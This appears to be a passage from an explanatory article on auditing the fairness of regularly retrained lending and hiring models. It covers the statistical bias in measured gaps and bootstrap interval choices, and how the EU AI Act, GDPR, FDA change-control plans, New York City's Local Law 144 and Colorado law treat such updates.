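$$D = \frac{100}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\big|g^{\text{updated}}_t\big| - \big|g^{\text{old}}_t\big|\Big).$$

Here $T$ is the number of periods and $g_t$ is the difference between the groups' true-positive rates in period $t$. The old model stays fixed, while the updated one may change each period. A negative $D$ means updating reduced the average gap, and the factor of 100 expresses $D$ in percentage points.

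In the example, the old model has a true-positive rate of 50% in both groups. The updated model has rates of 50% and 55%, so the true value of $D$ is +5 points. Each period's audit includes 500 people with the relevant outcome from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger.

Because the old model's true gap is zero, chance errors in either direction make its measured absolute gap larger, as in the diabetes study. The standard error of the gap is 2.5 points, and the average size of an error is about 0.8 times that, or 2 points. The updated model's gap is far enough from zero that its errors mostly cancel out. The audit therefore subtracts about 2 points too many and estimates an increase of about 3 points on average.

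Smaller samples make the problem worse.

| People per period, smaller and larger group | Average measured gap, old model (points) | Average measured gap, updated model (points) | Average estimate of $D$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 and 400 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Auditing more periods doesn't remove this bias. Over ten periods, the estimates vary only about a third as much, but they cluster around 3 instead of 5. In 2,000 simulated audits with the largest sample, only 12% of the 95% intervals from a standard method contained the true value. However, 58% of the audits correctly reported an increase. If an update had instead closed a 5-point gap, the audit would have underestimated the improvement by the same amount.

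One remedy, which Ceross and Zhu didn't test, is to average the signed gaps across periods and then take the absolute value. With ten periods, this would bring the average estimate in their example to about 4.4 points. The remedy works only if the gap favours the same group throughout, because gaps in opposite directions would cancel.

### More conclusions and more mistakes

An audit also needs a rule for deciding when a change is large enough to report. Ceross and Zhu use a margin of 0.5 points. The audit reports a reduction if the whole 95% interval for $D$ is below −0.5, and an increase if the whole interval is above +0.5. If the whole interval lies between those limits, the audit reports that any change is within the margin. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

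Auditors calculate the interval with the *bootstrap*, which draws thousands of new samples from the audit data and recalculates $D$ for each. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of the results, and the basic method reflects that interval around the original estimate. Suppose the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −3.2 to +0.4. The basic interval then runs from −4.4 to −0.8. Both are 3.6 points wide, but only the basic interval excludes zero, so auditors would report a reduction only if they used the basic method.

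The comparison of methods used 20 simulated histories of regular updates, with 100 audits of each history and 1,250 people per period in each audit. A third method used the basic interval with smaller bootstrap samples.

| Method | Intervals containing the true value | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 85% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
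| Basic, smaller samples | 79% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

On the same data, basic intervals gave almost five times as many correct conclusions as percentile intervals, but fourteen times as many wrong ones. Thirteen of the 43 wrong conclusions were that updating had reduced the gap when it had not. Among audits that reached a conclusion, the share that were wrong rose from 4% with percentile intervals to 10% with basic ones. These figures come from one simulated setting, and in some others the basic intervals contained the true value more often than the percentile intervals did.

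The percentile method was safer here, but it was inconclusive in 96% of audits. An organisation could mistake those inconclusive results for evidence that nothing had changed, or try several methods and report the most favourable result. Ceross and Zhu therefore recommend fixing the margin before anyone sees the results and explaining why the method suits the data. An audit report should also state which models, people and periods it covers, how the auditors obtained the cases and labels, and how each group fared under both models.

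### Can an auditor approve updates in advance?

A full audit can take months, by which time the lender may already want to change the model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies which changes would leave the model's demographic-parity gap the same. Yan and Zhang had earlier required an updated model to give the same answers on the audited cases, which rules out almost any meaningful update. Ajarra and Basu instead ask the owner to declare a family of models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the gap from the current model's decisions on a sample of people, then looks for models in the family with the same gap. In a "weak" audit the auditor has to find one such model, and in a "strong" audit all of them.

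The number of cases needed depends on how many ways the family of models can treat the two groups. For example, a straight line can divide three people into approved and refused in eight ways. If two people belong to one group and one to the other, Ajarra and Basu count only five distinct patterns of treatment. Auditing the gap between groups can therefore require less information than learning everything about the model. But halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples the sample, and an audit is impossible if the family is so flexible that its VC dimension is infinite.

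For a family of 1,000 models, the theorem's formula gives about 86,000 cases for a weak audit accurate to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Measuring one known model's gap that precisely takes fewer than 800 people from each group. Auditing each update once it exists would be easier, unless the lender expects to switch models very often.

The guarantee also allows a large gap between groups to remain. Because the measure ignores direction, a switch from favouring group A by 10 points to favouring group B by 10 points counts as no change. The theory assumes that the mix of applicants stays the same, so the gap could drift if that mix changes after the auditor approves the update.

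### When does retraining require a new approval?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. It classes credit scoring and hiring tools as *high-risk* and requires their *providers*, the companies that develop or sell them, to complete a conformity assessment before release. A provider needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

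It is unclear how this applies to routine retraining. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European regulation think tank, describes a retailer that regularly retrains a hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data are of the same kind, but the model's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. The paper treats this as a borderline case. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when the paper appeared in June.

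CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A lender could describe monthly retraining on a twelve-month window there and so cover years of updates. That would protect group B only if the plan also limited how much worse the model's results for B could become before the lender had to stop.

CERRE also describes a hospital where one model's risk scores set the alarm thresholds for another model, which monitors patients after surgery. If the first model's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, the second model may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. An audit that compared only the old and new versions of the first model would miss this.

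The United States takes a similar approach to medical devices. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. Under FDA guidance, a plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan could therefore specify the training window and the minimum performance for each group of patients.

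The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then become subject to the Act only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption could give a lender a reason to keep an old design. The amended text doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change.

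### Audits on a fixed schedule

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the previous year. A tool that its vendor retrains every month could change twelve times between audits.

The city's audits compare selection rates by dividing each group's rate by that of the group selected most often. In the invented lending table, the updated model approved 72% of group A and 56% of group B, a ratio of 0.78, down from 0.89 under the old model. Such an audit would show that the update made selection rates less equal, but not that it narrowed the gap in true-positive rates from 10 points to 3. The city's 2023 rules also let the auditor exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data when calculating ratios, so the groups with the noisiest results may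 get no ratio.

Colorado has moved away from scheduled checks. As Liu describes, its 2024 law required an impact assessment when an organisation deployed a system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. A replacement law, signed on 14 May 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, drops the assessments and focuses on telling people that a system is in use, explaining unfavourable decisions and providing human review. These measures may help a refused applicant challenge a mistake, but an explanation of one decision can't show that an update has made results worse for a group.

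The AI Act also requires providers to collect data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, under a *post-market monitoring* plan. The Act doesn't specify what should trigger a review. The July 2026 amendments removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard plan and instead require it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Liu argues that market changes should determine when audits happen, since the Cook County study found that unfairness could change while assessed values stayed fixed. For a lender, that might mean an audit whenever default rates or the mix of applicants changed faster in one group than in another. But these signals are weakest for the groups that most need protection, and repayment outcomes arrive late. These triggered audits would work best alongside a yearly audit, which would catch changes that monitoring missed.

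### Rules on keeping and using data

Under the *storage limitation* rule in the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation such as a lender may keep data that identify people only as long as it needs them for its stated purposes. People can also ask the lender to erase their data, although there are exceptions, such as when another law requires it to keep the records.

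An EU-hosted course chapter, *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, explains that a request for erasure may also affect a trained model. It cites the European Data Protection Board, which in 2024 told organisations to consider techniques for removing or suppressing personal data in trained models. Deleting a borrower's file may therefore not be enough if someone could still extract their details from the model.

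The AI Act's data rules can favour keeping more data. They require training data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect, which is hard to achieve for a small group with only a few months of records. But providers must also examine their data for bias and, according to AI Act Explorer's *Article 10*, consider where it came from and why any personal data was originally collected. A lender couldn't reuse twenty years of loan files just because it had them.

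Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Training on more recent loans wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because those loans have selective labels too. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether the rule covers a model that stays fixed between scheduled updates.

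To check for bias, the lender needs to know which group each person belongs to. The GDPR gives extra protection to some of this information, including ethnicity, religion and health, but not to sex or age. The AI Act's new Article 4a, added by the July 2026 amendments, allows organisations to use the protected kinds of data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The previous version covered only providers of high-risk systems, but the new one extends to *deployers*, the organisations that use such systems, and to other kinds of AI. In January 2026, the EU's data-protection bodies had recommended tight limits on this extension, according to the National Law Review.

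An organisation can use Article 4a only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective. That condition may be easier to meet for a small group, since synthetic records can leave out its rarer members. The organisation also has to restrict access to the data and record why it needed them. No other party may receive or access the data, which could make it difficult to use an outside auditor.

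### When deletion removes the evidence

Article 4a also requires the organisation to delete the protected data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This rule suits a one-time correction, but a gap can reopen without any change to the model, as happened with some of the surgical predictions that Davis and colleagues studied, and every update can create a new one.

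Suppose the lender needs ethnicity data to tell groups A and B apart. If 85% of borrowers in both groups repay, each month's loans include 2,125 good borrowers from A and 85 from B. Suppose also that the model approves 80% of the good borrowers in each group, so the true gap is zero. The table shows the average gap that an audit would measure by chance alone.

| Ethnicity data available for | Good borrowers from B | Average measured gap (points) |
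|---|---|---|
| 1 month of loans | 85 | 3.5 |
| 3 months | 255 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 1,020 | 1.0 |

If the lender deletes the data after each monthly correction, it will struggle to tell a fair model from one with a gap of several points. It can keep anonymous totals from earlier audits, such as the number of people in group B each model approved. Those totals show how earlier versions performed, but the lender can't run a new model on them.

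Storage limitation causes a similar problem for training data. In the earlier example, the best window was about three months for group A and nine for group B. A single three-month deletion rule would suit A but make the estimates for B much less reliable. A lender could argue that it needs B's records for longer, but to apply different limits it would have to keep a record of everyone's group, which may be hard to justify.

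Even keeping the old model for comparison may require a legal reason. According to the course chapter, a trained model can retain information about individuals and may therefore fall under data-protection rules, unless the organisation can show that nobody could extract personal data from it. This should be easy to show for a simple scorecard with a few dozen parameters. If the old model is a large neural network, the lender may have to protect it as carefully as the records it was trained on and eventually delete it too.
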